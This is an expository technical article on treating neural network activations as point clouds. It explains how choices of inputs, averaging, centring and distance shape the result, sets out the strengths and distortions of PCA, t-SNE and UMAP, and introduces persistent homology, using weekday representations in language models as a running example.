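# Activations as point clouds: what embedding methods, topological descriptors and linear probes show about neural networks

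## From activations to a point cloud

A neural network computes its output in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, that represents the input. A language model, which predicts the next word of a text, produces one activation at every layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word). Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in several of the studies below, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations.

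An activation of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The activations for many inputs, together with a way of measuring distance between them, form a point cloud. Elman did something similar in 1991, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). He applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a cloud varies most, to the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word.

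Researchers examine such clouds with three kinds of methods. Embedding methods, such as PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, place the points in two or three dimensions so that people can see them. Persistent homology records the distance scales at which clusters, loops and voids appear and vanish in the cloud. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on the frozen network's activations to predict a chosen property.

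Embedding methods, topological descriptors and linear probes all start from a finished point cloud, and by then the researcher has made several choices that affect the result. The days of the week are a useful example because their order is familiar. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) wrote twenty sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and filled each one with each of the seven days in turn. For each sentence, they recorded the vector at the day name from the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) reads from and adds to. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gives 140 points in 4,096 dimensions.

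### Inputs, layer and position

Almost everything varies in ordinary text, unlike in templates, where little changes apart from the day. Gupta and colleagues also took 49,678 sixteen-token excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, each ending in a day name. They projected the activations onto the plane in which the seven days form a ring. Points for the same day scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of a radius apart, so the clouds for different days overlapped.

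They then replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions, which removes whatever the preceding text contributes equally to all seven days. The scatter fell to 0.23 of a radius and seven separate clusters appeared. The earlier picture is also correct, but it includes the effect of context, which this one mostly leaves out.

Layer and position matter at least as much. In the same excerpts, a classifier could identify the day almost perfectly from the activation at the day name, from the earliest layers onward. A few words later, its accuracy was near chance at most layers, and the ring was roughly a tenth as large.

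A more extreme case comes from Mamba, an architecture that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. *Lost in State Space* (2026) uses cosine similarity to compare ten sentences on unrelated subjects, including cats, quantum mechanics and pizza. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The final states had an average similarity of 0.9999, compared with 0.453 for vectors made by averaging the same network's outputs over all tokens. The final states alone make the network seem barely to distinguish the sentences, although the averaged outputs show that it clearly does.

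A convolutional layer produces a grid of positions for each image, with a vector of c numbers at each position, so building a point cloud from an image network also requires choosing which positions to use. In *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022) took p positions from each of N images, which gave N × p points in c dimensions. In different experiments they chose a position at random, kept every position, kept only the longest vector, or favoured positions that cover the foreground object. These methods produce different samples of the same layer, so a shape found in one sample may not appear in another.

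### What counts as a point

The researcher can keep all 140 day vectors or average them into seven, one per day. Studies differ in which vectors they average together. Gupta and colleagues group sentences by the day they name. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) use questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and group them by the correct answer, so their point for Wednesday comes from prompts that mention Monday, Sunday and other days. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) average over every occurrence of a token in a corpus of 1.5 to 2 million tokens.

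Averaging cancels much of what context contributes, so plots of averages look clean. It also discards the spread, so seven averages cannot show whether the clusters behind them overlap or what lies between them. Both weekday studies draw a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, but all of the curve except those seven points is interpolated. The order of the points is still a real finding. Gupta and colleagues checked that the shortest closed tour through the averages follows the calendar, which is one of 360 possible circular orders.

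The third option is to use feature directions as the points. A single activation mixes many concepts, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model that researchers train to pull them apart, by rebuilding each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For an activation x, the SAE computes

x̂ = D · ReLU(E · x)

where E and D are learned matrices and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty, λ times the number of non-zero entries in ReLU(E · x). (In practice a smoother penalty stands in for the count.) The columns of D are the feature directions. A dictionary with 20,000 columns gives a cloud of 20,000 points, none of which belongs to any particular sentence.

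Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped such directions by cosine similarity and found a group for the days of the week. Groups like this can be expected because an SAE tends to represent a circle with many similar directions spread over the circle's plane. Two perpendicular directions would be enough, but both would have to be active at nearly every point on the circle, which the penalty discourages. The team then rebuilt each activation using only the directions in the day group. This again produced a cloud of individual activations, now with most other content filtered out. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days lay in order around a circle.

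### Centring, rescaling and distance

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. Cosine similarity compares their directions from the origin and ignores their distances from it. Centring subtracts the cloud's average from every point, which puts the origin at the middle of the cloud. This leaves every Euclidean distance unchanged, because all the points shift together, but it can change cosine similarities completely.

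Suppose Monday has the vector (8, 4), Tuesday (9, 3) and Thursday (4, 2). Their average is (7, 3), so after centring they become (1, 1), (2, 0) and (−3, −1).

| Measure | Monday–Tuesday | Monday–Thursday | Monday's nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, centred or not | 1.41 | 4.47 | Tuesday |
| Cosine similarity, not centred | 0.990 | 1.000 | Thursday |
| Cosine similarity, centred | 0.707 | −0.894 | Tuesday |

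Thursday lies halfway between the origin and Monday, so their cosine similarity is 1 without centring. Tuesday becomes the nearest neighbour if we use Euclidean distance instead, or if we centre the points before computing the cosine.

The uncentred cosines are all close to 1 because the toy cloud sits well to one side of the origin. Real activations often do the same, a property called anisotropy. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) reports substantial average similarity between residual-stream vectors in GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and much less, though still some, in Llama-2. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) explains that this can make raw similarities misleading. An average similarity of 0.95 between a word's vectors in different sentences suggests that its representation barely changes with context, but 0.95 is unusually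 low if two random words average 0.99. The study corrects for this by subtracting the random-pair average at each layer. Adler and colleagues centre the cloud before computing any of their measures.

Rescaling every vector to length one makes Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank neighbours in the same order, because the squared distance then equals 2 minus twice the cosine. It also discards length, which may carry information. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", Gupta and colleagues found that the activation moved towards the centre of the ring as the two days became equally likely. Rescaling within the plane of the ring would erase this movement.

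### Directions or curved manifolds

Much of this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode concepts as directions, or as linear subspaces, of activation space. The best-known example comes from older word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if one direction represented gender. Engels and colleagues split the traditional version into two claims, that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line and that an activation is a sparse sum of such representations, and they dispute only the first.

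Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. A single counterexample would refute the strong form, but the weak form is almost impossible to refute. They argue that a testable claim has to specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. In one of their examples, a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes reached 62–75% accuracy when classifying the piece on a square as black or white, and 99% when classifying it as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent.

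A representation manifold is a curve or surface in activation space whose positions correspond to values of a concept. It can represent the days of the week as a loop, whereas a one-dimensional direction can't place every day next to both the day before and the day after. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) formalizes the idea by defining a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the years of a century or the dates in a year. If the values map continuously and one-to-one to points on the unit sphere, the points have the same topology as the concept, so the years form an open curve and the dates form a loop. If, in addition, the cosine similarity between the points for nearby values depends only on the distance between those values and falls as that distance grows, then length along the curve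 is proportional to distance in the concept, however much the curve bends.

On this view, straight-line distance is the wrong measure for points far apart on the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues compared distances between activations with distances between the model's output probabilities, measured along the curve those probabilities form. For months, the output distances had a correlation of 0.89 with distance along the activation curve and 0.53 with straight-line distance. For weekdays the figures were 0.99 and 0.89, so the weekdays alone are rather weak evidence for preferring distance along the curve.

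The two ideas are also closer than their names suggest. A circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so a ring of days fits the broader version of the linear hypothesis. Researchers still dispute whether positions along the curve, including those between the observed points, play a role in the network's computation.

### Four questions

Claims about point clouds tend to run together four questions that need separate evidence:

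1. Can a researcher recover the information from the activations?
2. How do the sampled points lie relative to one another?
3. How much of the cloud's variation does that structure account for?
4. Does the network use it?

If a linear classifier can recover the day of the week from a model's activations, that is only weak evidence of how the days are arranged, because the classifier only needs the seven clusters to be separable. In 4,096 dimensions, seven tight clusters are separable almost wherever they lie, and shuffling the days around the ring would not change the classifier's accuracy. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what day is three days after Friday?" and examined the last token. Just after layer 18, they could isolate the answer in a small subspace well enough that swapping this part between prompts changed the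 model's reply as predicted. However, they could not reliably find a circle of answers there until layers 22 to 25.

A clear arrangement can account for a modest share of the variation, and a plot of it would look much the same if the share were large. When Gupta and colleagues used prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}", the days formed a ring in the plane of the second and third principal components. Differences between days made up 96% of the variance within that plane, but the plane held only 25% of the cloud's total variance. The first component, which mostly tracked clock time, held 19.5% on its own. These prompts varied in only two respects, so the ring's share in ordinary text is presumably smaller.

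Even a dominant structure in the activations may play no part in a given computation. On prompts that pose weekday sums, Engels and colleagues found that the days formed a circle in the top two principal components of the activations at the day name, in many layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Llama-3.1-8B has such a circle as well, but Feucht and colleagues traced its calendar sums to ordinary base-10 addition. To find the month six months after August, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. GPT-2 also has a circle of days, but it gets only 8 of 49 weekday sums right, and random guessing would get about 7. However, Engels and colleagues changed the answers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B by moving the activation around the circle. These results are compatible if the circle represents the day named in the question and the addition happens elsewhere, so researchers who claim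 that a network uses a shape need to specify which step uses it.

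## Two-dimensional maps: PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

An embedding method has to change some distances between points when it maps a cloud from 4,096 dimensions to two. For example, 4,097 points can all be the same distance from one another in 4,096 dimensions, but at most three can on a plane. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP differ mainly in which distances they distort.

### PCA

PCA subtracts the cloud's average μ from each of the n activations x and computes the covariance matrix

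C = (1/n) Σ (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ

which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. The eigenvectors of C are the principal components. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, define the first component as the direction that captures the most variance, and each later one as the direction that captures the most of what remains, at right angles to those before it. An eigenvalue is the variance along its component. Dividing it by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the component's explained variance. A PCA map plots the points' coordinates along two components, usually the first two.

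After centring, the three toy days from the previous section are Monday (1, 1), Tuesday (2, 0) and Thursday (−3, −1). Their first principal component is the direction (0.96, 0.29), which explains 95% of the variance. The days' coordinates along it are 1.25, 1.91 and −3.16. Projecting onto this component barely changes the distance from Monday to Thursday, from 4.47 to 4.41, but shrinks the distance from Monday to Tuesday by more than half, from 1.41 to 0.67.

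PCA mostly preserves long distances, because they contribute most to the variance, and can shrink short ones to almost nothing. A projection also never lengthens a distance, so points that are far apart on a PCA map are at least that far apart in the original space, but points that are close together on the map may not be close in the original space.

### t-SNE

Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) in 2008. It is designed to keep each point's neighbours close, but preserves little of the points' overall spread.

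The algorithm first turns distances into affinities. If d_ij is the distance between activations i and j, the affinity of i for j is

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k≠i exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

so the affinities of each point for all the others sum to 1. The width σ_i controls how fast affinity falls with distance. Users don't set it directly. They choose one number for the whole map, the perplexity ρ, and the algorithm finds the σ_i for each point at which the entropy of its affinities equals log₂ρ. A point that divides its affinity equally among 30 others has a perplexity of 30, so perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours that count. Points in crowded regions get a small σ_i and points in sparse regions a large one, which evens out differences in density. The size of a cluster on the map is thus a poor guide to how spread out it was.

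Next, the algorithm makes the affinities symmetric, with p_ij = (p(i|j) + p(j|i)) / 2n. It defines affinities between the map positions y in a different way:

q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_k≠l (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹

The numerator here has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls slowly at large distances. A Gaussian with σ = 1 drops to 0.01 at a distance of 3.0, while this function reaches that value only at 9.9. Moderately distant points can therefore spread out on the map instead of crowding together in the limited space of a plane.

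Finally, t-SNE moves the map positions by gradient descent to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of affinities:

KL = Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

If the map separates two neighbours, their p_ij is large and their q_ij is small, so the pair adds a lot to this sum. A pair with a tiny p_ij adds very little, so minimising the sum does almost nothing to preserve long distances. The sum also has many local minima, and which one a run reaches depends on where the points start.

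### UMAP

Uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP), published by McInnes, Healy and Melville in 2018, starts from a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours. Each link has a weight p_ij between 0 and 1. Islam and Fleischer (2025), in *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP*, give the corresponding similarity on the map as

q_ij = 1 / (1 + a‖y_i − y_j‖²ᵇ)

with a = 1.58 and b = 0.89 by default. Neither p nor q has to sum to 1 over all pairs, unlike in t-SNE. The loss is a cross-entropy:

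L = −Σ [p_ij log q_ij + (1 − p_ij) log(1 − q_ij)]

The first term pulls linked points together, and the second pushes unlinked points apart. Computing the push for every pair would be slow, so for each link UMAP samples a few random points and applies the push only to those.

Islam and Fleischer show that each attractive step in UMAP multiplies the gap between two neighbours by 1 + 2λf, where λ is the learning rate and f is a negative number that depends on their distance. If λf is −0.25, the gap halves. If it is −0.75, the points pass each other and end up half as far apart, on opposite sides. If it is below −1, the step leaves them farther apart than before. With the default settings and a learning rate of 1, this happens to any neighbours closer than 1.07 map units.

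UMAP avoids the problem by lowering the learning rate to zero during the run. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the average distance between neighbours was 0.56 with this schedule and 1.71 with a constant rate. The gaps between clusters depend mostly on the repulsion. Tight clusters and wide gaps on a UMAP map therefore partly reflect the optimiser's settings.

### Maps of network activations

Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, studied DeepRx, a neural network trained to recover transmitted bits from noisy radio signals. They wanted to know whether one of its layers sorts signals into distinct types. They summarised each channel's activations as a distribution and ran HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that leaves points in sparse regions unassigned. When they tuned it to assign as many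 signals as possible, nearly all the signals fell into one cluster, and scores for cluster quality were close to zero.

A UMAP map of the same layer showed a continuous path ordered by signal-to-noise ratio. Tuononen and colleagues concluded that this ratio is a key factor the network has learned, which fits how conventional receivers adapt gradually to noise. The map and the clustering agree, which makes the lack of clusters fairly convincing. The claim about learning is weaker, because noise changes the input itself gradually, so a receiver with random weights might produce a similar path. The number of paths also depended on how the activations were summarised. An older method gave one path, and the team's new method gave two that met at low signal-to-noise ratios.

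They also tried running UMAP first and clustering its output. This usually produced more clusters and more unassigned points. A few settings assigned nearly every point to a cluster, but these settings didn't work consistently across layers, and the team dropped the approach.

Astronomers have used such maps to inspect a classifier that separates real events, such as supernovae, from false detections in telescope images. Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, report that the classifier's uncertainty was highest along the boundary between the two classes, and that the false detections contained unlabelled subclasses. The uncertainty trend is easy to confirm from the classifier's outputs, but inferring new subclasses from a map is riskier because some embedding methods can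 exaggerate weak groupings.

### What a clustered t-SNE map implies about the data

Arora and colleagues (2018) and Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) proved that if the data consist of sufficiently well-separated, roughly spherical clusters, t-SNE produces a map with those clusters. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) recounts these results. The guarantee doesn't cover the converse, that clusters in a map reflect clusters in the data. Real data also don't always meet the conditions. Yang and colleagues (2021) collected real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show even after reasonable tuning.

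But a researcher who sees clusters in a map needs to know the converse, whether the data have clusters too. Bergam and colleagues proved that the strength of the clusters in the data can't be determined from the map.

The cause is visible in the formula for p(j|i). Suppose we add a constant C to the squared distance between every pair of points. Each exponential becomes

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

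The factor exp(−C / 2σ²) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The affinities and their entropy are therefore unchanged for any σ, and a given perplexity still corresponds to the same σ. Because the later steps use only the affinities, the loss function and the maps that minimise it are also unchanged.

Consider­ing two clusters of four points each, we set the squared distances to 1 within a cluster and 9 between clusters, then add 100 to every squared distance. The silhouette score measures how well the clusters separate. For each point, it is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no separation. The affinities below use σ² = 2, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 4.8.

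| Quantity | Original | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within / between clusters | 1 / 9 | 101 / 109 |
| Distance within / between clusters | 1 / 3 | 10.05 / 10.44 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Affinity for each point in the same cluster | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| Affinity for each point in the other cluster | 0.038 | 0.038 |

In the original data, points in the other cluster are three times as far away as points in the same cluster. After the shift, they are only 4% farther away than points in the same cluster, but the t-SNE map is the same.

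Bergam and colleagues proved that for any dataset with clusters, and any fraction between 0 and 1, there is another dataset that has that fraction of the original's silhouette score but the same t-SNE maps at every perplexity. They built such an "impostor" for a standard set of 2,638 blood cells. Its points were almost equidistant, but its map was essentially indistinguishable from the real one. Researchers often run PCA before t-SNE, in which case the maps are no longer guaranteed to be identical. In the team's tests with two simulated clusters, however, datasets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar maps.

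Ordinary noise can produce this shift. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.11 in each of 4,096 coordinates adds about 100 to every squared distance (2 × 4,096 × 0.11² ≈ 99), give or take about 2. If the constant comes from noise, t-SNE benefits from ignoring it, and Bergam and colleagues accept that this may help to filter out high-dimensional noise. In a network's activations, however, the constant may come from everything else the network represents about the text. The shift preserves the order of each point's neighbours, so a t-SNE map can still be good evidence of how points lie relative to one another, but it can't show how much of the cloud's variation the clusters account for.

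### Unstable maps and hidden outliers

Because of the same cancellation, shrinking a dataset and then adding a constant to its squared distances makes all its points nearly equidistant but leaves its t-SNE maps unchanged. By doing this to two datasets, Bergam and colleagues proved that any two maps t-SNE can produce from n points can come from datasets whose squared distances are arbitrarily close. In a demonstration with 200 points, they obtained very different maps from datasets whose squared distances differed by about 1%. They chose these changes deliberately, so we can't infer much from the result about how often ordinary noise would have the same effect. But points in high dimensions tend to be nearly equidistant, and that is when small changes in distance can produce very different maps.

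Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added one point at the average of the data, the clusters disappeared from the map. In high dimensions, the average is closer to most points than they are to each other, so it becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every point and takes up the affinity they would otherwise have with each other. Plotting an overall average alongside individual activations risks causing the same problem.

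The effect also appeared when the team mapped activations from the language model RoBERTa for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points designed to connect the topics roughly halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE map. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not damage the clusters.

The drawback of that tolerance is that t-SNE hides outliers. Bergam and colleagues measured how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the gap between it and the remaining points by the diameter of those points (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). They proved that in a t-SNE map of many points this ratio can't exceed about 3.27, however extreme the outlier was in the data. In practice it rarely exceeded 0.2. Each point's affinities must sum to 1, so even a very remote point has a strong affinity for some other points, and the algorithm pulls it toward them. On a sample of 5,050 financial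 records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while PCA kept most of the frauds separate.

UMAP has similar problems, although the evidence is experimental. The blood cells and their impostor gave similar UMAP maps, but with the clusters in different positions. UMAP was also very unstable when the points were nearly equidistant. Adding a single point did less harm than in t-SNE, but UMAP tended to put outliers deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE tended to leave them at the edge.

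### The dispute over distortion

Most of the evidence on how these maps behave with real data comes from single-cell genomics, where each point is a cell and each coordinate is the activity of a gene. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on t-SNE and UMAP maps with those in the original space. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common, was consistently above 0.7, so the two sets shared fewer than 14 of their 30 neighbours on average.

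The maps also distorted larger-scale structure. Chari and Pachter ranked cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings on the maps correlated at most 0.4 with the original ones. They also found groups of cells that were all equally close together and groups that were all equally far apart, but both kinds looked equally scattered on the map. In another test, two methods for merging datasets mixed the cells to a similar degree in the original space, but UMAP made one result look well mixed and the other separated. They concluded that such maps are "counter-productive" for exploring data.

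They also trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant, and on two measures of quality the elephant scored as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but objected that both measures concern long distances and spreads, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They tested instead how often a cell's 10 nearest neighbours on the map correctly predict its type. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time on every dataset with t-SNE and UMAP, and less than 62% of the time with the elephant and PCA. The published cell types came from clustering, which might have favoured maps that show clusters, so they repeated the test on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

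Lause and colleagues accept that individual neighbours change. They found that the maps kept under 40% of each cell's 10 nearest neighbours, but they argue that the replacements come from nearby and usually belong to the same type. Their numbers seem to me to support this argument for claims about groups, and the elephant comparison looks unfair there. Chari and Pachter's criticism still holds for claims about a particular point and its neighbours.

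Lause and colleagues also found that the maps had much higher silhouette scores than the original data. They suggest that distances in high dimensions don't reflect structure well, and that it may be better not to preserve them. The theorem of Bergam and colleagues gives a less favorable explanation, which is that t-SNE ignores any constant added to all the squared distances. Both explanations can be true, and the extra separation is a benefit only if the part of the distances that t-SNE ignores is noise.

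Neither side recommends using map coordinates in later calculations. Lause and colleagues would still use the maps to form hypotheses and then test those hypotheses in the original space.

### How maps respond to small changes in the data

A researcher could have collected a different sample of activations. In *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026) tested how much maps change when the data change slightly. They resampled the points, duplicated outliers or added a little noise, then redrew each map. For t-SNE and UMAP, they repeated this with five random seeds. They scored the maps on trustworthiness, which is high when neighbours on the map were also neighbours in the data, and continuity, which is high when neighbours in the data remain neighbours on the map.

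On five datasets, t-SNE generally scored higher than UMAP on both measures, but good scores didn't guarantee a stable map. On a dataset of developing worm neurons, t-SNE showed clear paths of development. Adding a small amount of noise made the paths less distinct, and some collapsed towards the centre. On blood cells, duplicating outliers equal to 2% of the data blended two groups that had looked more separate.

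In the BBC result, by contrast, 1,100 outliers did not harm the t-SNE map. The difference may arise because an exact duplicate is at distance zero from its original, so it changes that point's neighbourhood as much as any added point can.

The scores also don't always measure what a reader cares about. For the worm neurons, Hasan and colleagues compared PCA with multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all distances. Multidimensional scaling did better on most of their measures, but the PCA map showed several known paths of development more clearly.

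### How PCA can mislead

PCA has no random seed or perplexity to set, and its axes have a definite meaning, but it is sensitive to extreme points because variance depends on squared distances. On the worm neurons, duplicating outliers equal to 1% of the data made most of the visible paths in the PCA map collapse or merge.

High-variance components aren't necessarily the relevant ones either. Two clusters that differ only along a low-variance direction will overlap completely in the first two components. PCA can also show groups and outliers that aren't there. Chari and Pachter note that this can happen when the points are equidistant, because the data then have no preferred directions and the map amounts to a random projection.

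Curves are a subtler problem. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through an example from neuroscience in which every neuron has the same bell-shaped response z(t), but each response is shifted by a small time τ. To a good approximation,

z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τz′(t)

so the shifts add the slope of the curve, z′(t), as another pattern of variation, and larger shifts add further derivatives. PCA returns these as separate components that look like waves of increasing frequency, although there is only one signal.

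Smooth change produces similar waves without any shared signal. Imagine a sequence in which every step has the same length and is at right angles to all the earlier steps. The sequence never turns back, and its first and last points are the farthest apart. Let u run from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. For a long sequence, the coordinates along component k are proportional to

cos(πku) / k

The first component explains 61% of the variance and the second 15%, for a total of 76%. Since cos(2πu) = 2cos²(πu) − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, which looks like a process that turns around halfway. The start and the end have the same value on the second component only because they are at the ends, but a reader could mistake this for a meaningful similarity.

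A plot of the second and third components is more misleading, because the path crosses itself and encloses the centre, making an open sequence appear to contain a loop. A direct check on any claim that a network represents something as a circle is to compare the first and last items in the original space. They should be neighbours in a real cycle, but in this sequence they are as far apart as any two points.

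### Checks that make a map usable as evidence

The random seed is the easiest thing to vary. If a cluster or path appears in only some runs, it is not worth interpreting. *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (Kobak and Berens, 2019) recommends starting t-SNE from a PCA map, which helps it represent the overall layout. This also makes runs resemble one another, so a stability test should include some random starting positions. It should also vary the perplexity, the number of neighbours in UMAP, the preprocessing and the sample of inputs.

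Agreement across runs doesn't rule out exaggerated clusters, because every run minimises the same loss. Trustworthiness and continuity compare the map with the data instead. For n points and neighbourhoods of size k, trustworthiness is usually defined as

T = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) · Σ_i Σ_j (r_ij − k)

where j runs over the points that are among i's k nearest neighbours on the map but not in the data, and r_ij is j's rank among i's neighbours in the data. Continuity swaps the roles of the map and the data. Both equal 1 when the neighbourhoods match exactly.

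A map can have a high trustworthiness score despite many errors. Suppose that, with 1,000 points and k = 10, 8 of every point's 10 neighbours on the map are wrong, and these have an average rank of 50 in the data. The trustworthiness is still 0.97, because 50th out of 999 is close. A map can therefore replace most of the exact neighbours and still group points sensibly. An average can also hide a region where the map fails badly, so Hasan and colleagues colour each point by its own score. *FADEx* (Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the map stretches or shrinks the space around each point, which neighbour ranks don't measure.

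These scores also can't detect the additive shift, because adding a constant to every squared distance leaves the ranks unchanged. The two versions of the eight-point example therefore get identical trustworthiness and continuity for the same map. The silhouette score distinguishes them, but only if we compute it from the original distances. A value of 0.04 from those distances means that the wide gap on the map doesn't measure the gap in the data. The clusters may still be real, since noise in thousands of dimensions can lower the score of a genuine cluster.

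The final check is to test the claim without the map. For clusters, this means computing distances or running a clustering algorithm on the original activations, as Tuononen and colleagues did, and then repeating the analysis on a new sample. For a path, it means testing whether nearby values of the proposed variable correspond to nearby activations. If the claim is that training produced the structure, the same measurements must also give different results in an untrained network.

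## Persistent homology and Mapper: measuring shape without drawing it

Persistent homology works directly from the distances between activations, so it avoids the distortion caused by fitting the points into a plane. However, it depends heavily on those distances, which can be misleading in thousands of dimensions.

### From distances to bars

The usual construction is the Vietoris–Rips complex. At a given scale τ, it has an edge between any two points at most τ apart, a filled triangle for any three points that are all within τ of one another, a filled tetrahedron for any four, and so on in higher dimensions. As τ grows from zero, the complex gains pieces and never loses any.

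At each scale, homology counts the complex's separate components (H0), loops that triangles don't fill (H1) and voids (H2). Each of these features has a birth, the scale at which it first appears, and a death, the scale at which it merges with another or fills in. Its persistence is death minus birth. A barcode draws each feature as a bar from birth to death, and a persistence diagram plots it as the point (birth, death).

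The four corners of a square with sides of length 1 give a simple example. Below scale 1, no edges connect the corners, so there are four components. At scale 1 all four sides appear and join the corners into one component, so three H0 bars end at 1 and the fourth never ends. The sides also enclose an empty middle, so a loop is born at 1. At √2 ≈ 1.41 the two diagonals appear. Every set of three corners now forms a triangle, and these triangles fill the square, so the loop dies with a persistence of 0.41.

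The count can be checked with a formula. A graph with V points, E edges and C components has E − V + C independent cycles, and H1 is this number minus the number of independent cycles that triangles fill. At scale 1, the square has 4 − 4 + 1 = 1 cycle and no triangles, so H1 is 1. At 1.41 it has 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 cycles, and triangles fill all three, so H1 is 0.

### Seven points and a continuous ring

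If seven points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, like the days of the week, two points k steps apart are at a distance of 2 sin(πk/7). This distance is 0.87 for one step, 1.56 for two and 1.95 for three. The loop is born at 0.87, when neighbouring points connect.

At 1.56, points two steps apart also join, forming seven triangles, but the loop remains because none of them covers the centre. To do so, a triangle's three sides must go all the way round the circle, which takes seven steps, and three sides of at most two steps each span only six. At 1.95, points three steps apart join and the loop is filled in, giving it a persistence of 1.08.

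This bar comes from seven isolated points, though its length looks like good evidence of a ring. The table compares these points with two clouds of 140 points each, as many as the weekday study has with twenty templates.

| Points on a circle of radius 1 | Loop is born | Loop dies | Deaths in H0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, evenly spaced | 0.87 | 1.95 | 6 at 0.87 |
| 140, in seven tight clusters | about 0.87 | about 1.95 | 133 near 0, 6 at about 0.87 |
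| 140, evenly spaced | 0.04 | 1.74 | 139 at 0.04 |

All three clouds have one dominant loop, so a long H1 bar can't distinguish a continuous ring from seven separate groups, but the birth scale and the H0 bars can. In the evenly spaced ring of 140 points, the loop appears as soon as neighbours join. In the clustered cloud, points within each cluster join almost immediately, but the loop appears only when the scale reaches the width of the gaps between clusters. Interventions are needed to test whether the network uses positions inside those gaps.

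### H0 measures spacing

H0 has a simpler description without triangles. Suppose we go through the pairwise distances from shortest to longest and keep each link that joins two separate components. The links we keep form the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points. Each link in the tree ends one H0 bar, so n points give n − 1 finite bars, each as long as the link that ends it.

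The distances between the three toy days in the first section are 1.41, 4.47 and 5.10. The two shortest links connect all three points, so the finite H0 bars have lengths 1.41 and 4.47. *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (Damrich, Berens and Kobak, 2023) points out that computing only H0 amounts to single-linkage clustering, an older method that repeatedly merges the two closest clusters.

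If every activation doubles in length, every H0 bar doubles too, although the shape is the same. Sampling more inputs from the same region usually makes the bars shorter. Differences between two layers' H0 barcodes are therefore hard to interpret unless both clouds have the same number of points and a similar overall scale.

### The stability theorem

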